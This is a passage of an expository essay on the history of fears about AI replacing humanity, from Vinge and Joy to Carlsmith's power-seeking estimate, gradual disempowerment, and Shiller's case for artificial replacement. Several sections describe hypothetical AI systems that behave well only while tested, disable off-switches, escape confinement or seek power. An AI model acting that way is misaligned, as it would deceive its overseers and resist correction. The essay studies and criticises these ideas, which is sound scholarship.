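Moravec expected humanity to have a comfortable retirement before machines replaced it, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought there might be no time for one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The runaway that followed might take a month or two, or a day or two. Humans solve problems far faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to outpace us by a similar margin. He took the idea of a runaway from Good's intelligence explosion, but thought Good had avoided its worst consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits".

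Vinge distinguished two routes to superhuman intelligence. One is artificial intelligence, and the other is what he called intelligence amplification, which improves people by connecting them more closely to computers and to one another. Through amplification, a large computer network and its users might "wake up" together as a single superhuman mind. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be the easier route because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain.

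Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building a machine mind, but he was no longer sure. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. This counts against the assumption that successors who began as humans would be less dangerous because they share our aims, since some of those aims are aggressive.

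Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all. Every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country banning it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also rejected two ways of controlling the result:

- **Confinement.** He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the jailers would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who could surely devise some "helpful advice" that led to an escape.
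- **Built-in rules.** Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build the unrestricted kind.

The argument about rules also depends on competition. It fails if buyers prefer machines they can trust, or if every serious competitor accepts the same rules. Vinge assumes neither will happen.

Vernor Vinge called himself a technological optimist but wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing the singularity from a thousand years away. He thought extinction might not be the worst outcome, since superior beings could keep minds like ours as components in larger systems. The best he could hope for was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly. In notes for a later talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he was still asking how to make the bad versions less likely. He could ask this while thinking the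 singularity was inevitable because he compared it to an avalanche, which people may be able to nudge before it starts.

Vinge's forecast is harder to reconcile with his claim that our models fail at the singularity. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with him whether posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to insects. If they would be, it is hard to see how Vinge could know that the human era will end. The new minds might equally leave us alone, for reasons we could not follow.

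### Joy and the case for stopping

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried that his own work might help make these forecasts true. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil at a conference and read part of Kurzweil's next book. One passage disturbed him, and readers of the book learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski wrote it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls the bombings criminally insane but admits that he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

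Kaczynski expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make them better. He does not predict that machines will seize power or that people will decide to hand it over. Eventually, the decisions that keep society running become too complicated for any human, and people can no longer switch the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide". Turing had imagined keeping machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but on Kaczynski's account nobody would dare to do this, even if the switch still worked.

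He also considers what happens if humans keep control. A small elite would then run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. It might kill everyone else, reduce the birth rate until they died out, or keep them as contented as domestic animals. This is a serious problem for Moravec's pension plan, which relies on the majority to outvote the owners. Majorities have so far been able to refuse to work or fight, but neither refusal would matter much in a fully automated country.

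Joy worries most that engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He fears that small groups will be able to build them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. Much of this danger has nothing to do with successors, since an engineered plague could kill everyone without taking humanity's place. When he discusses replacement, Joy thinks computers powerful enough for Moravec's robots are likely by 2030. He is "very uncomfortable" with the thought that he may be building tools for humanity's replacement, partly because years of trying to make software reliable have taught him that engineers overestimate their abilities. He also rejects Moravec's consolation, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

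Joy proposes relinquishment, which means giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He rejects fleeing into space because it would leave most people behind, and he rejects building defensive shields because he thinks they would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. His main precedent is biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally after concluding that others could easily copy them once they existed, and an international convention followed in 1972. Joy would add inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of ethics that required scientists to report violations.

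The precedent shows that Vinge was wrong to treat every competitive advantage as irresistible. It also shows how hard enforcement would be, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy points out that robotics and genetics are commercial technologies, so inspectors would have to examine private companies as well as military laboratories. He does not say exactly which research should stop. A reply on a transhumanist website, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already studied these questions.

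Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to the changes. Moravec told Platt much the same. This may well be true, but the dependence on machines that Kaczynski described sets in while people are getting used to each change.

### De Garis and the war over the machines

Joy hoped that people could agree on what to give up, but Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2005), expects them to fight about it. He thinks the dominant political question of this century will be whether humans or artilects (his name for godlike artificial intellects) should be the leading species on Earth.

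His Cosmists want to build artilects and regard doing so as almost a religious duty. The Terrans want humans to remain dominant and would kill to stop artilects from being built. A third camp, the Cyborgists, want to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their own brains. Terrans would have little reason to accept this as a compromise, because a Cyborgist who kept adding parts would end up as the kind of being they feared.

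De Garis considers himself a Cosmist even though he predicts that the war will kill billions. According to joebot.xyz, he expects it within a few generations and bases the death toll on the late twenty-first-century weapons he thinks the two sides will use.

For the war de Garis forecasts to happen, Terrans would have to believe that artilects were close and that politics could no longer stop them. Each side would also need an army, and states would have to split along these lines or line up against one another. De Garis cites the violence of human history, which makes such a war conceivable, but people have also settled many deep disagreements about technology through law, or lived with them. His argument is stronger as a warning about timing. If Terrans thought artilects would be unbeatable once built, they would have a reason to attack before anyone knew whether artilects were dangerous.

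### The dates

Moravec told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to match humans by the mid-1980s, and that around 1978 he decided it would take another 20 years. In *Mind Children* he allowed forty years, according to the Social Science Research Council, and he gave Platt a date of 2040. Later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he conceded that robotics had failed "rather completely" to live up to earlier predictions and gave 2050, about 65 years later than the date he had expected roughly 25 years before.

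Some of these forecasts are about computing power, and others are about machine intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expects cheap machines to have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. That is easier to predict than what people will manage to do with it. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a response to Joy's essay, argues that people can predict new engineering but not new science, and that understanding intelligence requires new science. On that view, people cannot use a trend in computing power to predict when a thinking machine will be built.

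In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom responds to the record of failure by saying that early researchers were too optimistic about timing, but that this does not mean machines will never match us. He is right, but he defends only the claim that it will happen some day. Moravec also made predictions that could be checked sooner. He expected general-purpose robots to spread through factories, warehouses and offices between 2000 and 2010, and eventually to reach some households. That first wave did not arrive on time. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. He named exact years because Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising artificial intelligence within thirty years for the past thirty years.

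### Where the machines would get their goals

All four authors expect human rivalry to play a large part, whether among companies, countries or political camps. None of them assumes that the machines would hate anyone. In Moravec's economic argument, the machines don't need goals of their own, since the robot that undercuts Ana does what its owner wants. Kaczynski's drift into dependence could also happen with obedient machines, and de Garis's war could start before any artilects existed. These three scenarios could therefore end badly without the Independence step of the displacement argument, the claim that the new beings' aims do not depend on ours.

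Vinge needs that step, and he supports it mainly by comparing humans with rabbits. But rabbits did not design humans, and people who build a machine have at least a chance to shape its goals. Vinge does not describe how they would try or what would go wrong inside the machine, and neither do Joy and de Garis.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec describes a company in which powerful reasoning programs make the plans, while much simpler programs reward or punish possible outcomes and so determine what the company tries to achieve. He suggests that humans could build all of company law into the simpler programs. He recognises that a company might find "creative interpretations of the laws", and says that people would need a period of tuning to make it follow the intended spirit of those laws. He does not explain how people would know that the tuning had worked, or how they would correct a mind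 that understood the law better than they did.

In space, the Exes would rewrite themselves, with nobody tuning them, and those with unsuitable principles would die out. Moravec expects most of them to remain decent, because immortal beings with excellent memories would prefer to deal with partners they could trust. That gives Exes a reason to treat each other well, but it protects Ana much less, because she has nothing to offer that a machine cannot supply more cheaply.

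## The later argument about catastrophic risk from AI, and how it differs

Moravec left open how people could check a machine's goals and correct them if they were wrong. In the 2000s, a group of philosophers and computer scientists began to build an argument around these two problems. Some were transhumanists, including Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. These researchers worry about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend.

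The argument has four steps:

1. Orthogonality. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not want anything humans would recognise as good.
2. Instrumental convergence. Machines with very different final goals would still have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.
3. Difficulty of training. It is hard to give a trained system exactly the goals its makers intend.
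4. No second chance. If a capable enough system has the wrong goals, its makers may be unable to correct it.

None of these steps requires a machine to hate anyone, feel proud or wish to rule.

### Intelligence without good intentions

Bostrom (2012) gave the first two steps their usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book *Superintelligence*, explains that everything else the agent does serves that goal. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The machine could be brilliant at geology and robotics without ever evaluating whether the counting was worthwhile.

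Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. The exceptions include very simple systems, which may not have enough memory for complicated aims, and minds with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a superior mind would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. He cites David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire might override the machine's moral beliefs, or the machine might be superb at planning but unable to grasp moral truths. Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans his life with normal care except that he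 never minds pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit calls this irrational, but Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative, because the definition already leaves the goals open. Some critics also say the wider argument shifts between different meanings of "intelligence". Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This doesn't show that such agents are likely, and intelligence and good goals might still go together in most of the machines people actually build.

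Carlsmith (2021) grants this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and credits the point to David Chalmers. He doubts, however, that moral truth would have this effect. If you program a machine to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it will get better at losing rather than conclude that it ought to win. Orthogonality therefore removes one reason for confidence, the belief that a machine that seems much wiser must also be kind. It doesn't establish how often machines would be unkind, which depends on how people make them.

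### How a harmless goal could do harm

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with harmless goals could still behave in harmful ways. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and keep their goals from being altered, though he also discussed exceptional systems that would try to change their own goals.

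Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people with very different plans all have a reason to do it, since not filing causes trouble that would disrupt those plans. He expects intelligent machines to pursue survival, stable goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources for the same kind of reason.

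A machine whose final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it a better goal, because it would then calculate fewer digits. Greater intelligence and better technology would speed up the work, and more matter and energy would let it build more computers. Humans might get in the way, and their bodies and cities contain matter it could use. Turing's idea of cutting the power might fail, because the machine would have a reason to disable the switch before anyone reached it.

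Giving a machine a modest goal does not guarantee that its effects will be small. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. When it has finished, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to check repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop if there is no penalty for using resources and it has no better use for them. A designer might prevent this by penalizing resource use, or by letting the machine stop once it was 99% sure.

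Bostrom had described a similar accident a decade earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002). A superintelligence is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Carlsmith likewise says that an AI could be dangerous without hating humans or even wanting the atoms in their bodies, because harming people could be useful to it if they threatened its objectives or competed with it for power.

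Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents are likely to seek these means, and he describes cases where they would not. An agent with reliable expert advice might see no point in becoming cleverer. One that wanted others to trust it might change its own goals so that it valued keeping promises as an end in itself. One with powerful rivals might find that they had already taken the resources it wanted. His argument for unlimited expansion is about an agent that has no serious rivals and cheap space travel, and so is already dominant. Instrumental convergence therefore explains how a dominant machine would behave better than it explains how a machine would become dominant.

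### Training, testing and correction

In current machine learning, as Carlsmith describes it, developers search for a system that performs well by some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding its objectives. If developers penalise a system every time they catch it lying, it might learn not to lie, or it might learn only to avoid lies that they would catch. Its training record could look the same in either case.

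A system with the wrong goals could also have a reason to behave well during tests, because passing them would let it act in the wider world, but it would need to know when it was being tested. The argument, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents it, depends on some systems knowing that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith does not know how common such deception would be. The system would have to care about what happened after the test, expect to gain from deployment, and fool people who were looking for this behaviour.

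Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why people might deploy a system they did not trust. In it, scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they do not care about helping people and would take power if that got them more food. At first the scientists confine them to a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, and the chimpanzees could produce a vaccine quickly. Politicians and companies that use the chimpanzees start to beat those that do not, and the chimpanzees gradually gain influence over the outside world. Everyone may know that this is dangerous and still find a good reason to go ahead. Vinge had made a similar argument about competition.

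Carlsmith then considers whether people could correct their mistakes. He expects early systems to fail in ways that people notice, such as trying to escape from a confined environment, and he thinks these "warning shots" would help but might not be enough. Developers might fix the behaviour they saw without changing the objective that produced it. More capable systems would misbehave less often in front of observers, either because they had better goals or because they were better at predicting what observers would catch. Some people would also carry on despite the warnings, as they have with climate change, which continues even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on it in the 1980s.

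Some precedents are also hopeful. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, and countries have so far refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith thinks that a frightening AI failure could bring product recalls, new laws or even a global ban on some systems, and that these might well be enough. They would be less likely to work if AI advanced so quickly that an unstoppable system followed soon after the first warning.

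### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would involve. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true.

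| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
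| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith's figures predate the release of ChatGPT and are now useful mainly as an example of how to set out the argument. A reader can change one number and see what follows. Someone who regarded the first two premises as certain, and agreed with him about the other four, would get just under 10%.

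Carlsmith tells readers to treat the numbers as very uncertain. His lowest and highest plausible values gave overall probabilities of about 1% and about 40%. He also warns that dividing an argument into many premises can lower the total, because people are reluctant to call any one premise nearly certain. A version with three premises again gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions. The total also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. He adds that most of the people he talks to about the subject already worry about it, which may have biased his estimate upward.

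The premises resemble those of the displacement argument, with some changes of emphasis. Carlsmith does not assume that superior machines would win. If misaligned systems did a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, he puts the chance that they would go on to disempower humanity at 40%. He also does not assume an intelligence explosion or a single all-powerful machine. He points out that chimpanzees have little power compared with humans, even though no one human rules over them. Many AI systems could similarly leave humans powerless while competing with one another.

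By contrast, he puts the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe at 95%, and admits that he has not thought about this very much. Fukuyama and Agar focused mostly on this kind of question, asking what humans would lose and whether they had any right to keep it.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Two works published in 2025 gave very different accounts of how AI could end human control. One is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which appeared in September. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025), by two business-school researchers in Tunisia, summarises the book's reasoning as the claim that an AI which became too powerful would eventually destroy humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody fully understands how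 the latest models work. People once wrote programs by hand and could inspect every line, but they now grow models by training them on huge amounts of text.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane find the book too speculative. They object that nobody had observed an AI system improving itself autonomously, and that a model's obscurity does not prove that it is conscious or has its own strategy. The first objection describes the systems of 2025, while the book's title is a conditional claim about more powerful ones. The second is correct, but the book's argument does not need a conscious machine. Obscurity matters because it prevents developers from checking a machine's goals by reading its program. Being uncertain about those goals is far from enough to show that everyone would die, as the title claims.

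Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to provide what people want. Those that kept humans in charge would lose out to competitors that did not.

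Moravec had already made the economic part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable, even while the economy grew. This is what happened to Ana, the warehouse worker whose upkeep rose whenever her robot rival's did. They also describe a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

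Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful than Moravec about what would happen next. He expected voters to tax the robot companies and live on the proceeds. They argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines for policing could ignore its citizens more safely. They compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their people. The comparison only partly supports their case, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs people to run its government, which a fully automated state would not.

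Kaczynski's account of people drifting into dependence on machines, which disturbed Joy, is also close to this. Kulveit and colleagues add that each loss makes the next one harder to resist, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their account therefore has more in common with Moravec and Joy than with Yudkowsky and Soares. It could come true even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, as Moravec's warehouse robot did. The idea of a machine that becomes too powerful and destroys humanity goes back to Good and Vinge, who expected machines to far surpass humans very quickly. If researchers learned to give each machine the right goals, they might prevent that disaster, but Ana could still be left without an income.

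In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that humans can lose it without any AI gaining it. They also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes between AI systems that dominate people, those that undermine people's ability to get what they want, and those that take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with domination, whereas gradual disempowerment could lead to the other two outcomes even if every AI system remained obedient.

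Gradual disempowerment requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed many people, those people could strike or refuse orders, and gradual disempowerment might remain incomplete.

### When replacement is not a catastrophe

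People who write about these dangers often call them existential risks. Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition refers to "intelligent life" rather than "humanity", the replacement of humans by posthuman successors would not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe.

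Imagine three futures:

- People have fewer and fewer children until the last human dies peacefully. Conscious machines, which humans made, continue to pursue science, friendship and art.
- A machine kills everyone and fills the solar system with computers that calculate pi.
- Humans live comfortably for as long as the Earth can support them, under a permanent ban on becoming or building anything posthuman.

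Someone who fears successors as such would see the peaceful extinction as a loss and the permanent ban as a success. Bostrom's definition can reverse both judgments. The conscious machines are intelligent life that began on Earth, so if their potential is intact, their replacement of humans need not count as an existential catastrophe. The ban would count as one, of the type Bostrom calls a "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity can never develop into posthumanity. The treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed could contribute to a crunch if it were permanent and too effective.

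The machine that calculates pi is an awkward case because it too is intelligent and began on Earth. Bostrom nevertheless lists a badly programmed superintelligence among his "bangs", the disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. *Existential Risk* later refers to the destruction of life's potential for "desirable future development", which would cover this case, since calculating pi forever is presumably not desirable. But this relies on a judgement about what is desirable, which the displacement argument also requires to get from Dominance to Loss.

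Bostrom's usage is not entirely consistent. Right after the definition, he writes that in an existential risk "humankind as a whole is imperiled". IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that this is a different idea, and that many people use the term to mean a threat to our own species. In that sense, the peaceful extinction is a catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses an existential risk but disagree about whether it would be bad for worthy machines to replace us.

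*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk makes a posthuman future an obligation rather than a possibility, so that anything less is a failure. It also criticises him for excluding genocides and world wars from existential risks. Bostrom does call those events terrible for their victims, and a classification of risks need not rank everything that matters. Still, the objection is a good reason not to treat "existential" as another word for "bad". If machines killed every living person, that would be murder on a vast scale, even if the machines went on to flourish.

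Carlsmith tries to avoid this dispute by focusing on consent. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might be right, especially if they were conscious and cooperative, and that they might even have a just claim to political rights. But he wants people to make that choice knowingly, without machines forcing it on them. This gives him a reason to oppose an accidental takeover even by worthy successors, although such a takeover might do much less harm to the long-term future than his 95% estimate implies.

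### The older fear and the later argument compared

The table separates gradual disempowerment from misaligned power-seeking, the danger Carlsmith describes, because they differ from each other almost as much as from the older fear.

| | Older fear | Misaligned power-seeking | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | Enhanced humans, uploads or robots | AI systems with goals their makers did not intend | AI systems throughout companies, governments and culture |
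| Source of dominance | Greater ability, with human rivalry driving people to create it | Greater ability, and the usefulness of power for almost any goal | Institutions that no longer need people |
| Motive | Contempt or fear among the enhanced; none in Moravec's market | Some goal that power would serve, but no hatred or wish to rule | None beyond the ordinary motives of companies and states |
| Loss | Life, freedom, equality or importance | Human control, and perhaps most of the value of the future | Human influence, and eventually perhaps food and shelter |
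| Possible evidence | History, evolution and trends in computing power | Deception or power-seeking in tests and in use | A falling share of income for workers, and more decisions made by AI |
| Remedy | Treaties, relinquishment, shared citizenship or pensions from robot profits | Better control of goals, stricter testing, or not building the systems | Limits on AI's influence and stronger human control of institutions |

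The later argument took much from the older fear. Vinge's claim that competition would defeat caution reappears in Carlsmith's chimpanzee story and in the account of companies that drop human oversight. Writers on AI risk have also kept the comparison with animals, though Carlsmith treats it more carefully than Vinge did when he wrote about rabbits. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence does not always bring control. He also notes that chimpanzees did not deliberately shape human evolution, while people can shape many parts of the process that produces an AI.

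The later argument mainly adds reasons why machines' aims might not depend on ours, the Independence step that Turing and Vinge had left largely undefended. Later writers explain how even careful people could build a system with the wrong goals, and why it might then resist correction. Orthogonality also challenges Moravec's comparison of robots with children, since a machine could inherit human knowledge without any concern for humans.

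Researchers can also look for parts of this process in existing systems, whereas nobody in 1863 could have tested whether Butler's steam engines would enslave later generations. Chin and colleagues report that in 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed seven indicators of loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Finding such behaviour would support the claim that training can produce unintended goals, but it would not show that a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Failing to find it would be only partly reassuring, because a deceptive system would try to look harmless. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring quantities such as labour's share of income and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

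Enhanced humans have almost disappeared from the later argument. Carlsmith says his general warning about creating much more intelligent agents would apply to biological ones too, but his premises are about AI. Bostrom comes closest to the older subject when he discusses uploads. He thinks a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them as it became superintelligent, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A faithful upload would be less likely to devote itself to a goal like calculating pi, but it might still want the things people have used power to get.

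## The case for welcoming a successor

Carlsmith took it almost for granted that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but a few philosophers and AI researchers accept that machines may take humanity's place and deny that this has to be a loss. Moravec was an early example. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him describing himself in 1989 as an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Almost his only reason for welcoming this was that the robots would be our children, and later writers have tried to find a better one.

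### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is the most careful attempt to make this case. It argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural minds in every way that matters morally, so that artificial creatures could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings. Evolution shaped our bodies and minds for survival, not happiness, so we age, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly, but a designer would not need to copy any of these traits.

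Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those future beings are. He needs the last clause because almost any large decision affects who is born. If a country keeps burning coal, its people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. Two centuries later, the people living in the hotter climate would not have existed under a cleaner policy, so they cannot say that the coal made them worse off. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller concludes that our duties to the future must concern how well off the people who do exist will be, and cannot depend on harm to particular people.

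Shiller thinks that if it is wrong to choose a worse-off future population to save ourselves a little trouble, we also have reason to choose a better-off one when doing so is little trouble for us. He finds no good way to accept the first claim and reject the second. He adds that most large policies will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly justify any of them.

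Shiller argues that it would be "the good and decent thing" for humanity to let artificial successors replace it, but he rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He does not claim that anyone who refused would be doing wrong, and he allows that people may have a right to biological children.

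He considers the objection that hardship gives human life its depth. He replies that some of it may, but that it would be a remarkable coincidence if we had exactly the right amount, and designers could give artificial creatures whatever hardships were good for them. He answers the suggestion that we should improve humans instead by arguing that repairing an old design will probably be harder than starting again, and that even perfect humans would need farmland. He also thinks artificial creatures could be more varied than humans, who all have much the same bodies and interests.

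Shiller calls it somewhat selfish to fear machines because we could not predict or control them, but his own argument depends on that control. If developers cannot reliably give a machine the goals they intend, as Carlsmith and others worry, they cannot reliably give it a kind character or a happy life either. Shiller's plan would therefore require the work that people are doing to solve that problem.

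### The argument in numbers

With its premises written out, the argument for replacement runs as follows:

1. What makes a future good is the experience and achievement in it, and these count equally whoever has them.
2. Machines could have experiences and achievements of this kind.
3. With the same resources, machines could have more of them than humans could.
4. A future with more of what is good is better, even if different beings live in it.
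5. So replacing humans with such machines would be an improvement, provided the change did not cost too much.

Suppose the Earth can support 10 billion people in each century, each with a life worth 6 points on some scale of well-being, for a total of 60 billion points a century. Suppose also that an artificial being needs a quarter of the resources a person does and has a life worth 9 points. The same planet could then support 40 billion of them, for a total of 360 billion points a century. If the change made each member of the last human generation lose 1 point, there would be a one-time loss of 10 billion points and a gain of 300 billion every century.

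The result depends heavily on the premises, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Human future | Artificial future |
|---|---|---|
| All the premises hold | 60 billion | 360 billion |
| The machines feel nothing | 60 billion | 0 |
| A human life counts seven times as much as an artificial one | 420 billion | 360 billion |
| Only the average life matters | 6 | 9 |
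| Only effects on people already alive matter | 0 | minus 10 billion |

Each artificial life in this example is better than each human one, so both the total and the average favour the machines. The choice between the two measures would matter if the artificial lives were worth only 5 points each. Forty billion of them would still total 200 billion, so anyone who cared only about the total would have to prefer the machines even though their lives were worse than ours. Shiller avoids this conclusion by requiring that the new lives be significantly better. In a comment on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader makes the related point that someone might want to replace people with copies of an AI they admired without trying to maximise any quantity.

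The sums also support human extinction much less than they support making artificial beings. If the machines left 1% of the Earth's resources to humans, 100 million people could survive, and the total would fall from 360 billion to 357 billion, a loss of less than 1%. Shiller himself suggests that we could keep a "token number" of humans for the sake of diversity. Humanity would then survive, but it would lose its present place in the world and depend on the machines' goodwill.

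### If the machines feel nothing

If machines are not conscious, a planet full of them might contain brilliant work but nobody to enjoy it. Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that machines would be conscious, and especially that we could ever know. He outlines a case for machine consciousness, arguing that artificial parts could do what neurons do. A creature built from them in the right arrangement would act as we do, and it would then be hard to deny that it also felt as we do. This argument applies to machines that copy the structure of a brain, but is much less persuasive for machines that produce the same behaviour in some other way.

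Shiller warns against rejecting replacement on these grounds alone, because better science might remove the doubt. He is right, but while the doubt remains, it is a strong reason to wait.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the machines are conscious. The expected value of replacing humans now would then be 20% of 360 billion, or 72 billion points a century. That is more than 60 billion, so a simple calculation favours going ahead, despite an 80% chance of leaving the world without any conscious experience.

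The calculation changes if humans can wait. If the future lasts 100 centuries and one century of research would settle whether the machines are conscious, replacing humans now gives 7,200 billion points on average, and never replacing them gives 6,000 billion. Waiting gives 60 billion in the first century. Each of the other 99 centuries then gives 120 billion on average, because it is worth 360 billion if the machines turn out to be conscious and 60 billion if humans carry on. That adds up to 11,940 billion. So even someone who accepts every moral premise in the argument should not hurry, unless research could never answer the question or the chance to build such machines would pass.

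### Preferring our own kind

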